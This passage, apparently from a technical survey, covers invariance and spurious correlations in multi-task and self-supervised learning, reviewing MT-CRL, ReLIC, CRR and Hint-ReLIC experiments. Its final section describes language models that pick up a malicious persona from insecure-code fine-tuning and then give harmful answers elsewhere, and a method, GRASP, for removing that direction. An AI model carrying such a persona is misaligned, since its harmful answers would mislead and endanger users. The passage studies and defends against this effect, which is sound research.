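2a + log[(m e^b + (1 − m) e^(−b)) / (m e^(−b) + (1 − m) e^b)].

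When m is 1/2, the fraction equals 1 and the fries have no effect on the prediction. When m is 1, the second term is 2b, so the fries count as much as the burgers. The best predictor gives the fries some weight for every value of m except 1/2. (The formula printed in the paper gives the probability of the opposite label, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The paper also shows that a model trained on limited data will usually give the fries some weight even when m is 1/2, because it fits noise in the data.

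The damage can be severe when the evidence for the other task is clearer. Suppose a remark about the burgers is right 70% of the time, a remark about the fries is right 95% of the time, and the two labels agree 90% of the time. The best way to guess the burger label is to repeat the remark about the fries, which is right 86% of the time. If the labels later agree only 10% of the time, that guess is right 14% of the time, while the remark about the burgers is still right 70% of the time. Deleting the fries from the representation would fix this problem for the burger task but ruin predictions about the fries.

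Hu and colleagues tested the effect on two artificial data sets. In Multi-SEM, each of two binary labels determines the average of its own set of numbers, and the probability that the labels agree differs between training and test. In Multi-MNIST, each picture shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to identify the left digit and the right digit. No pair of digits appears in both training and test. To measure reliance on the wrong evidence, they calculated how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input, and what share of this response comes from the other task's part.

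| | Multi-SEM, separate | Multi-SEM, joint | Multi-MNIST, separate | Multi-MNIST, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 93.1% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy after the shift | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Share from the wrong part | 12.8% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 32.8% |

Joint training fitted the training data slightly better and did worse after the shift, so the cause was not a failure to learn both tasks. With eight tasks, accuracy was 71.9% for joint training and 79.7% for separate training, and the shares from the wrong parts were 59.4% and 43.5%. (The paper attributes these results to Multi-SEM, but its figures for two tasks match those for Multi-MNIST.)

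Separately trained models also relied on the wrong evidence, and did so more as the number of tasks grew. The formula predicts this, because the best predictor for the burgers depends on the data, not on whether a predictor for the fries is also being trained. Joint training makes the problem worse because the representation then already contains the evidence about the fries in a form that is easy to use.

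Their remedy, MT-CRL, divides the shared network into eight modules and learns a weight for each task-module pair. One penalty reduces duplication between modules, and another reduces the number of modules each task uses. A third penalty applies when changing a weight would help more in one environment than in another. They used the training and validation sets as the environments.

This gave an average relative improvement of 5.5% over plain joint training across five benchmarks, from 1.1% for film ratings to 8.2% for indoor scenes. Without the third penalty, the average gain was 3.0%, so a little under half of the improvement came from the invariance across environments. Two existing methods that only reduce conflicts between the tasks during training each gained 3.5%.

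Training each task separately was 2.7% worse than joint training on average, and 12.2% worse for indoor scenes. The benefit of sharing outweighed any leakage on three of the five benchmarks. On the other two, separate training was better, by 0.2% for film ratings and by 3.3% on Multi-MNIST, where Hu and colleagues had built in the shift.

Hu and colleagues' clearest natural example comes from the film ratings, where each genre is a task and the input includes the words of the title. The model for children's films relied on a module whose most important words included "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest that the word "club" linked these words to children's films, since it appears in the titles of some of those films and also alongside "strip" and "die" in crime and war films. With their method, the corresponding words were "Pink", "Parenthood", "Alice" and "Jungle".

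### A spurious pattern that changes from batch to batch

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that self-supervised training already consists of many tasks that disagree in this way. In contrastive learning, each edited picture has to be matched with a partner, called the anchor, which acts as its label. Each small batch of pictures is therefore a classification task with its own classes. They extend the argument to methods that hide part of a picture and reconstruct it, where the anchor is the complete picture.

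The features that happen to distinguish the classes vary between batches. If a batch contains a cow on grass, a camel on sand and a penguin on snow, the network can match the pictures by their backgrounds. If the next batch contains three cows on grass, the background helps little. Qiang and colleagues model each edited picture as a function of its anchor, an unobserved variable s and some noise. This function is the same in every batch, but the relation between s and the anchor changes. They conclude that no single causal correction can remove the spurious pattern from every batch.

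They propose to change the batches instead, so that s and the anchor are independent in each one. They call the result a post-intervention distribution, since setting s without regard to the anchor would produce it. They prove that if the anchor and s can be recovered from the edited picture apart from noise, a model that is optimal under all such distributions also has the smallest possible worst-case error over all relations between s and the anchor.

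To build the batches, the method first fits a model that estimates s and its relation to the anchor. It uses this model to calculate a balancing score, which statisticians use to make treated and untreated patients comparable, and then selects pictures with matching scores. In the example, the cow, the camel and the penguin would appear against similar backgrounds, so the network would have to rely on the animals.

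This deals with leakage but not with loss of information. Qiang and colleagues assume that s has no bearing on the task, which again assumes a single S shared across tasks. Someone who later wants to recognise terrain needs the background, and training on batches in which the background never helps does little to make the network represent it.

### Checking whether a family shares one S

Before training, a researcher can test the assumption by applying each proposed edit to some examples and checking whether it changes the correct label for any task. If it does, the edit does not belong in a shared S.

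| Edit to "Tasty burgers and crispy fries" | Burgers | Fries | Star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace "and" with "plus" | same | same | same |
| add "but terrible service" | same | same | may change |
| replace "crispy" with "soggy" | same | changes | may change |
| replace "tasty" with "bland" | changes | same | may change |

Xing and colleagues carried out part of this check when they built their test data. Two native speakers judged whether the edited sentences expressed the intended opinions, and accepted 93.9% of the laptop sentences and 95.2% of the restaurant sentences. When an edit added new aspects, however, they checked only whether the opinion about the target had stayed the same. To check a family, they would have to do this for every target in it.

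People also disagree about unedited sentences, so the judges should label both versions without knowing which one was edited. The sample must be large enough to detect rare changes. If none of 300 randomly chosen examples changes its label, the true rate of label changes is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Good results on one task cannot replace this check. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added colour histograms to a network's representation without changing its predictions. The representation became much more sensitive to changes of colour, but the network's performance on its own task could not have revealed this.

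After training, it is also worth testing whether the network ignores more than the edits were meant to remove. Ericsson and Gouk found that spatial edits made a network less sensitive to the direction of a lamp than appearance edits did, perhaps because moving the lamp hides parts of the object, much as cropping does. Training a simple classifier for each task on the frozen representation would expose such losses. To look for leakage, one can compare a task's accuracy when its label agrees with another task's label to its accuracy when the two differ.

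If an edit fails the check for some task, the researcher can drop the edit, leave that task out of the family, or apply the edit only in an adapter for the tasks that pass. In a family with a burger task and a fries task, remarks about the service can go into the shared S, but "crispy" has to stay in the representation, and the burger predictor has to learn to ignore it.

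## Training with augmentations, and what the experiments show

After a researcher chooses edits that preserve every label in the family, a network still has to learn to ignore what the edits change. Mitrovic and colleagues designed a training objective to teach this for photographs, Liu and colleagues for reviews, and Bevilacqua and colleagues for the steps of algorithms. All three objectives penalise a network for treating an input and its edited version differently, and all three improved results on altered test data. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from the penalty. None of the experiments tested whether invariance carries over from one task to another.

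### Edits in place of interventions

Mitrovic and colleagues treat each augmentation as setting S to some value. They crop a photograph to between 8% and 100% of its area, mirror it, change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, turn it grey, blur it, or invert its brighter pixels. A tight crop changes C if it cuts the dog out of a photograph of a dog.

Some edits resemble the do-operator more than others. Turning a photograph grey sets its colour regardless of what it was before. Shifting the hue slightly leaves a red car reddish, so its colour still carries information about anything that goes with red cars. Adding text to a review has the same limitation. If an editor adds "but terrible service" to all 1,000 invented reviews from the first section, crispy fries still go with tasty burgers, and P(positive | crispy) is still 0.74. A network trained on the edited reviews can learn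 to ignore the service, but the edits don't make the fries any less useful for predicting the label.

A penalty for disagreement between two versions of an input can only discourage reliance on something that differs between them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a data set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which the positive ones mention the ambiance and the negative ones don't. A model trained on these reviews learns to treat "ambiance" as a sign of a positive review. If the edits only add remarks about parking, the word is in both versions of a review or in neither, so a model that relies only on "ambiance" gives both versions the same label and the penalty is zero. Exposing the shortcut requires editing the word itself or testing on reviews that break the pattern, of which the researchers set aside 4,279.

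One way to widen the set of edits is to search the data for patterns to edit. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a certain word. A later stage tests the patterns using edited texts. Each task in a family would need its own list of patterns.

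### ReLIC: telling photographs apart

The objective of Mitrovic and colleagues, called ReLIC after the title of their paper, uses instance discrimination as the reference task. For an edited version of photograph i, the network's probability that its partner comes from photograph j is

p(j) = exp(φ(i, j)/τ) / Σ_m exp(φ(i, m)/τ),

where φ measures how similar the two representations are, and τ is a constant that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The loss for photograph i is

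−log p(i) + α × KL(p ‖ p′).

The logarithm is the usual contrastive loss, which is small when the network picks the right partner. The Kullback–Leibler term compares the whole list of probabilities p with the list p′ that the network produces from different edits of the same photographs. It equals Σ_j p(j) log(p(j)/p′(j)), which is zero only if the lists are identical, and α sets its weight.

Suppose that under one pair of edits the network gives the right partner a probability of 0.90, another dog 0.08 and a car 0.02. Under a different pair it gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The contrastive loss is 0.105 both times, but the KL term, which compares the two distributions, is 0.083. The change matters because the definition of invariance applies to the whole distribution of Y^R, including the probabilities of wrong answers.

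To test the method, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs without labels, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output with ImageNet's labels. They used two altered test sets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and blur, at five levels of severity. Corruption error on this set is the network's error as a percentage of that of an older network, AlexNet. Relative corruption error counts only the errors that the damage adds. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 of ImageNet's classes, including paintings, sculptures and cartoons.

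| Training | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 87.5 | 111.9 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 76.4 | 87.7 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 90.0 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with a target network | 70.8 | 88.4 | 76.2% |
| with labels | 76.7 | 105.0 | 63.9% |

SimCLR is a contrastive method that uses the same edits as ReLIC without the penalty, so the first two rows come closest to isolating the penalty's effect. On undamaged photographs, ReLIC was only one point more accurate than SimCLR (70.3% versus 69.3%), so most of the difference under damage is due to robustness. ReLIC's advantage over BYOL, a non-contrastive method that trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, was much smaller. But BYOL also pulls the representations of a photograph's edited versions together, so that comparison is between two ways of encouraging invariance.

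A finite set of training edits works better against some kinds of damage than others. ReLIC's edits include changes of contrast, and its error on photographs with altered contrast was 46.9, compared with 71 for the network trained with labels. ReLIC did worse than that network on elastic distortion, which resembles none of the edits, with an error of 97.4 compared with 85. But it also did worse on all four kinds of blur, even though blurring was one of the edits, so training with a related edit does not guarantee a lower error.

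The network trained with labels seems far better on ImageNet-R than ReLIC with a target network, with an error of 63.9% against 76.2%, but the comparison is doubtful. *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) reports the same error for ReLIC but an accuracy of only 24.0% for training with labels. That is an error of 76.0%, which reduces ReLIC's deficit from 12.3 points to 0.2. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that some evaluations restrict predictions to the 200 classes in the test, while others allow all 1,000.

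Mitrovic and colleagues also added their objective to a program learning 57 Atari games. The program exceeded human scores on 51 of them, compared with 49 when it used SimCLR or BYOL instead. This shows that the representation is useful for choosing moves, but the researchers did not vary any spurious patterns in the games.

In the ImageNet experiments, the network first learned to tell photographs apart (the reference task), and the classifier then named objects. The experiments tested only the naming on damaged pictures, so they don't show whether fog changed the network's predictions about which photograph it was given. They therefore can't show whether the robustness in naming objects came from invariance on the reference task.

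### Removing the background

Tomasev and colleagues extended ReLIC with an edit aimed at one spurious variable, the background. They trained a network, without labels, to find the main object in a photograph, and used it to erase the background from some of the training pictures. They also compared six versions of each photograph, four large and two small, instead of two. The new method, ReLICv2, reached 77.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, slightly above the 76.5% of a network trained with labels.

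Adding background removal to ReLIC with two large versions raised accuracy modestly, from 74.8% to 75.3%. In shorter training runs, SimCLR with the same extra versions and background removal reached 66.2%, against 67.5% for ReLICv2. The remaining 1.3-point gap may come from the penalty or from the target network, which SimCLR lacks. The original ReLIC reached 61.1% in these runs, below the original SimCLR's 64.5%, so its penalty gave no advantage when training was short and used the standard edits.

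ObjectNet contains photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, so it is a good test of whether the network ignores backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 23.8% with ReLIC to 25.9% with ReLICv2, compared with 26.6% for training with labels. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose only from 44.5% to 44.8%. Training ReLICv2 on a larger collection of 300 million photographs instead of ImageNet lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to about 33%. The researchers suggest that these photographs differ more from the test pictures than ImageNet's do.

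They also trained linear classifiers on 11 other image datasets, including birds, aircraft, food and textures. ReLICv2 did better than the other methods on 7 of them. It classified car models with 75.1% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a network trained with ImageNet's labels. These tasks were new, but the images were unaltered, so a network could do well on them while still relying on backgrounds, such as the road behind a car.

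### CRR: adding remarks to reviews

Liu and colleagues had labelled reviews, so they trained directly on the sentiment towards a named aspect. Their method is called CRR, for "causally relevant representations". For a review x with label y and an edited version x^a, the loss is

−log p(y | x) − log p(y | x^a) + α × KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x^a)).

The logarithmic terms shrink as the network gives the correct label a higher probability on each version, and the KL term shrinks as the two predictions get closer. With two possible labels, if the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the edited version, the logarithmic terms add up to 0.62 and the KL term is 0.23. A network certain of the correct label on both versions would have a loss of zero with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't change a perfect fit to the training data, but it affects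 which solution training reaches on the way there.

To edit a review, the program collects phrases about other aspects from the training data and adds one to three of them before or after the original text. For example, it adds praise for the sales associate and the screen size to "3D rendering slows it down considerably". These edits take much less work than counterfactual ones, where someone has to reverse the opinion about the target aspect, because they don't require identifying which words express that opinion.

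The program does need the label, however, because it picks phrases whose sentiment is the opposite of the target's. A true do(S = s) would choose the added sentiment without regard to the label. In the edited reviews, added praise indicates that the writer dislikes the target, and a network could learn to rely on this. The original reviews have the opposite correlation, since their writers usually feel the same way about every aspect. Mixing the two weakens both shortcuts, though it does not make S independent of the target's sentiment.

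They trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on laptop and restaurant reviews and tested it on the edited reviews that Xing and colleagues built. The strictest score counts an answer as correct only if the model is right on a review and all its edited variants.

| Training | Laptops, all variants correct | Restaurants, all variants correct |
|---|---|---|
| original reviews | 59.1% | 59.5% |
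| with counterfactual edits | 61.6% | 64.3% |
| with added remarks, no penalty | not reported | 59.3% |
| CRR | 64.6% | 63.3% |

In the restaurant column, adding the edited reviews without the KL penalty did not improve the score, and including the penalty raised it by 4 points. With BERT, an older and weaker model, the edited reviews alone raised the score from 50.6% to 57.2%, and the penalty added only 2 more points. The penalty seems to matter most when the model is strong enough that extra data doesn't help. Its effect also depends somewhat on its exact form, since swapping the two predictions in the KL term lowered the restaurant score from 63.3% to 61.2%.

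Breaking the laptop results down by type of edit shows what the two kinds of training achieve. The figures are accuracies on edited reviews.

| Edit in the test | Original reviews | Counterfactual edits | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse the opinion of the target | 61.5% | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| reverse the opinions of everything else | 83.7% | 55.1% | 85.8% |
| add remarks about other aspects | 80.5% | 66.6% | 84.6% |

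Reversing the opinion about the target changes the core part, C, and the correct answer, so it tests whether a model responds to C rather than whether it is invariant. Training on counterfactual edits made the model much better on this test but much worse when only the other opinions changed. A plausible explanation is that the model learned that reversed words anywhere in a sentence reverse the answer.

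The test that reverses the other opinions is more informative than the one that adds remarks, because CRR never trained on reversed opinions, while the added remarks closely resemble its own training edits. On the reversal test, CRR improved accuracy by 2.1 points for laptops and 1.2 for restaurants (from 84.8% to 86.0%), which suggests that invariance to one kind of edit extends a little to another. CRR's accuracy on the unedited reviews also rose, from 82.6% to 83.9% for laptops. This is evidence that the model had not simply learned to contradict the rest of the sentence, because that rule would fail on most ordinary reviews.

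Liu and colleagues present one further experiment as a test of their theorem. It uses MAMS, a collection of more complex reviews with several aspects per sentence. They took the models trained on restaurant reviews, fine-tuned them on 10% of the MAMS data, and tested them on MAMS. With CRR, the F1 score rose from 79.2% to 80.1%. On an edited version of MAMS, the share of answers that were right on all variants rose from 55.6% to 57.2%.

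The task in MAMS is still to identify how the writer feels about a named aspect, so the experiment changes the conditions but not the task. The models also received labels from the new collection, so the gain may partly reflect a better starting point for further training. A test of the theorem would have kept the representation fixed and used it for a different task, such as predicting the reviews' star ratings, while changing the spurious words.

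### Hint-ReLIC: the next step of an algorithm

Bevilacqua and colleagues trained their networks on CLRS-30, a benchmark of classical algorithms. For each training input, the benchmark supplies the correct output and "hints", which record the algorithm's intermediate state. The benchmark is difficult because its test inputs are larger than its training inputs, and a network that has learned to sort short lists often fails on long ones.

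Their method, Hint-ReLIC, enlarges an input in a way meant to leave the algorithm's next step unchanged. Suppose a depth-first search, which explores a network of nodes by following links as far as they go, has just reached node 4 from node 2. The hint to predict is that node 2 is the parent of node 4. The search always visits the lowest-numbered neighbour first, so new nodes with higher numbers can be attached to node 4 without affecting this step. Training makes the representation of "2 is the parent of 4" similar in the original and enlarged networks, and dissimilar to the representations of alternatives such as "3 is the parent of 4". These alternatives come from the same input, rather than from other examples as in ordinary contrastive learning. Like ReLIC, Hint-ReLIC adds a KL penalty to this contrastive loss.

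For sorting, the edit adds items to the end of the list but keeps the steps for the original list as the correct answers. This is exact only for insertion sort, as the paper acknowledges. Heapsort begins by arranging the whole list into a tree-like order, so an added item can change its first steps. Training then teaches the model to ignore items that affect the correct steps.

The baseline was an existing network for the benchmark. The paper's model also received an extra type of hint. The original hints record that item A points to item B, and the extra ones record that B has a pointer from A. The table gives the score on larger inputs as each component is added.

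| Algorithm | Baseline | + reversed pointers | + contrastive loss | + KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heapsort | 32% | 49% | 89% | 95% |
| quicksort | 71% | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| bubble sort | 80% | 81% | 94% | 93% |
| insertion sort | 75% | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | 47% | 46% | 71% | 72% |

Reversed pointers account for 17 of the 63 points that heapsort gained, and the contrastive loss accounts for most of the other 46. Across the 17 algorithms with both figures, the contrastive loss added about 12 points on average. The KL penalty added less than 1 and lowered the scores for 5 algorithms. The theorem about refinements requires the invariance that the penalty enforces, but Bevilacqua and colleagues accept that the penalty may not always be necessary in practice. The penalty probably adds so little because the contrastive loss already pulls the two versions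 of a hint together.

Heapsort improved more than any other algorithm even though its edits were inexact. Perhaps the added items rarely affect the hints used in the loss, or the contrastive loss may help for reasons unrelated to invariance, such as forcing the network to distinguish hints it had confused. An experiment with exact edits for heapsort could separate these explanations.

The experiment is a demanding test of robustness, because the enlarged training inputs have at most one more item than the largest original ones. It is also closer to the theorem's setting than the other experiments are, with a fine-grained task (identifying hints) and a coarser one (predicting the next step). But the scores measure the final output, which the network also learned from labels. Nobody measured how much the network's predictions on each task changed when the irrelevant items changed.

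### A direct test of transfer

An experiment on transfer would need inputs where the researcher can actually set S, labels for several tasks on those inputs, and a representation that stays frozen across the tasks. Rendered pictures of animals would work. The researcher chooses each animal's breed, coat colour and pose, and renders the same scene against every background. The researcher then trains a network to name the breed, penalising predictions that change with the background, and freezes the network.

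For each task and each background, the researcher trains a classifier on the frozen representation. The classifier trained on background i is then tested on background j, next to the one trained on j:

shift = (loss on j after training on i) − (loss on j after training on j).

With log loss and the best possible classifiers, the shift is the average KL divergence between the distributions of the target given R(X) under the two interventions. It is zero when the representation is invariant. Representations that occur under only one background would make the comparison meaningless, so the researcher should also train a classifier to predict the background from R(X). If this classifier is nearly always right, the representations under the two backgrounds barely overlap.

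Some backgrounds should be kept out of the network's own training, because failures on new backgrounds and on new tasks have different causes.

| Target | Backgrounds from the network's training | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| breed | did the penalty work? | does it extend to other interventions? |
| species | a check on the classifiers | the same check |
| coat colour | does invariance carry over to another task? | does it carry over under other interventions too? |

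The species row is a check, because merging breeds into species can't increase the divergence. A larger shift for species than for breed would mean the classifiers had too little training. Breed does not determine coat colour, so no theorem guarantees the result in the last row. If the shift were large for coat colour and close to zero for breed, the network would have the same fault as the representation in the example of tasty burgers and large burgers.

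Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is a task that the background influences, such as whether the animal stands out from it, where a useful representation should show a large shift. The other is a comparison of accuracy with guessing, because a constant representation shows no shift on any task that the background does not affect, yet does no better than guessing. The researcher should also repeat the whole procedure with networks trained without the penalty, and with training pictures in which background and coat colour are correlated.

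An easier version would reuse existing material. Tomasev and colleagues tested one representation on damaged ImageNet photographs and on undamaged photographs of birds and cars. Applying the same damage to the bird and car photographs, and measuring the shift for all of them, would give a first indication of how often invariance fails to carry over.

Existing measures of invariance don't fully replace this. *SEIS* includes an invariance score computed from the representation without using a target. In the deepest layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs, geometric edits raised the score from about 0.28 to 0.41. In a network trained to outline objects, they raised it from about 0.09 to 0.18 at the narrowest layer. The difference between the networks may reflect their tasks, since outlining an object requires its position, but their training data and designs also differed. A representation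 can also score low and still be invariant for a particular target.

### Spurious patterns that enter during fine-tuning

Recent work on language models examines another source of spurious patterns: fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model further on a smaller, specially chosen set of examples. The model can learn whatever those examples happen to share.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines why the language model Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers maths problems with two parts. The researchers fine-tuned models on varying amounts of the original data, with the phrase either kept or deleted. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, so the tendency did not come from the earlier training. Models used the phrase more often when more of their fine-tuning examples contained it. Deleting the phrase is an intervention on the training data that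 identifies where a pattern came from, whereas the edits in ReLIC and CRR change what a network learns from a given pattern.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, study spurious patterns that affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers about ethics or personal advice. This did not happen when the same kind of code came with an educational purpose. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the malicious persona behind the original examples as S and writing insecure code as the task. The intentions of whoever assembled the data are a common cause of both.

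Their method finds S without labels. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix of the model by roughly the sum of the changes that individual examples call for. They assume that the persona pushes the matrix in one direction u v^T in every example, while a complex task pushes it in many directions. The persona should then dominate the leading direction of the total change, which a singular value decomposition extracts. If m is the size of the average task signal, a that of the persona's and r the number of directions the task uses, the overlap between the extracted and true directions is at least

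1 − 2m/(a√r),

minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. With m = a/4 and r = 25, this is 0.9. The guarantee disappears if the task signal is strong and concentrated in a few directions.

The method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find this direction. It then discards the result and fine-tunes the original model again, removing the part of each update that lies along that direction. This preserves whatever the original model already represented in that direction.

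| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect elsewhere | Performance on the task |
|---|---|---|
| insecure code | harmful answers: 4.0% → 0.0% | vulnerable code: 93.9% → 92.3% |
| bad medical advice | harmful answers: 2.7% → 0.5% | adherence to the advice style (out of 5): 2.28 → 2.28 |
| right-leaning financial advice | right-leaning answers: 0.47 → 0.40 | financial content (out of 5): 0.77 → 0.99 |

Each arrow runs from the result with ordinary fine-tuning to the result with GRASP. In the financial experiment, the model gave a right-leaning answer to an unrelated political question with probability 0.34 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little more than half of the drift. The model scored 1.69 on financial content before fine-tuning, so the improvement there is less impressive than it looks.

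These experiments measure how a spurious pattern spreads across tasks, not whether invariance transfers. Neither theorem applies, since a label for a piece of code does not determine the answer to a question about ethics. The persona was also present in every insecure-code example, so the fine-tuning data cannot be used to compare different values of S. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also did not try to make the model's behaviour on the original task independent of the persona. In the medical experiment, they wanted the model to keep giving subtly bad advice on medical questions and to behave normally on all others.
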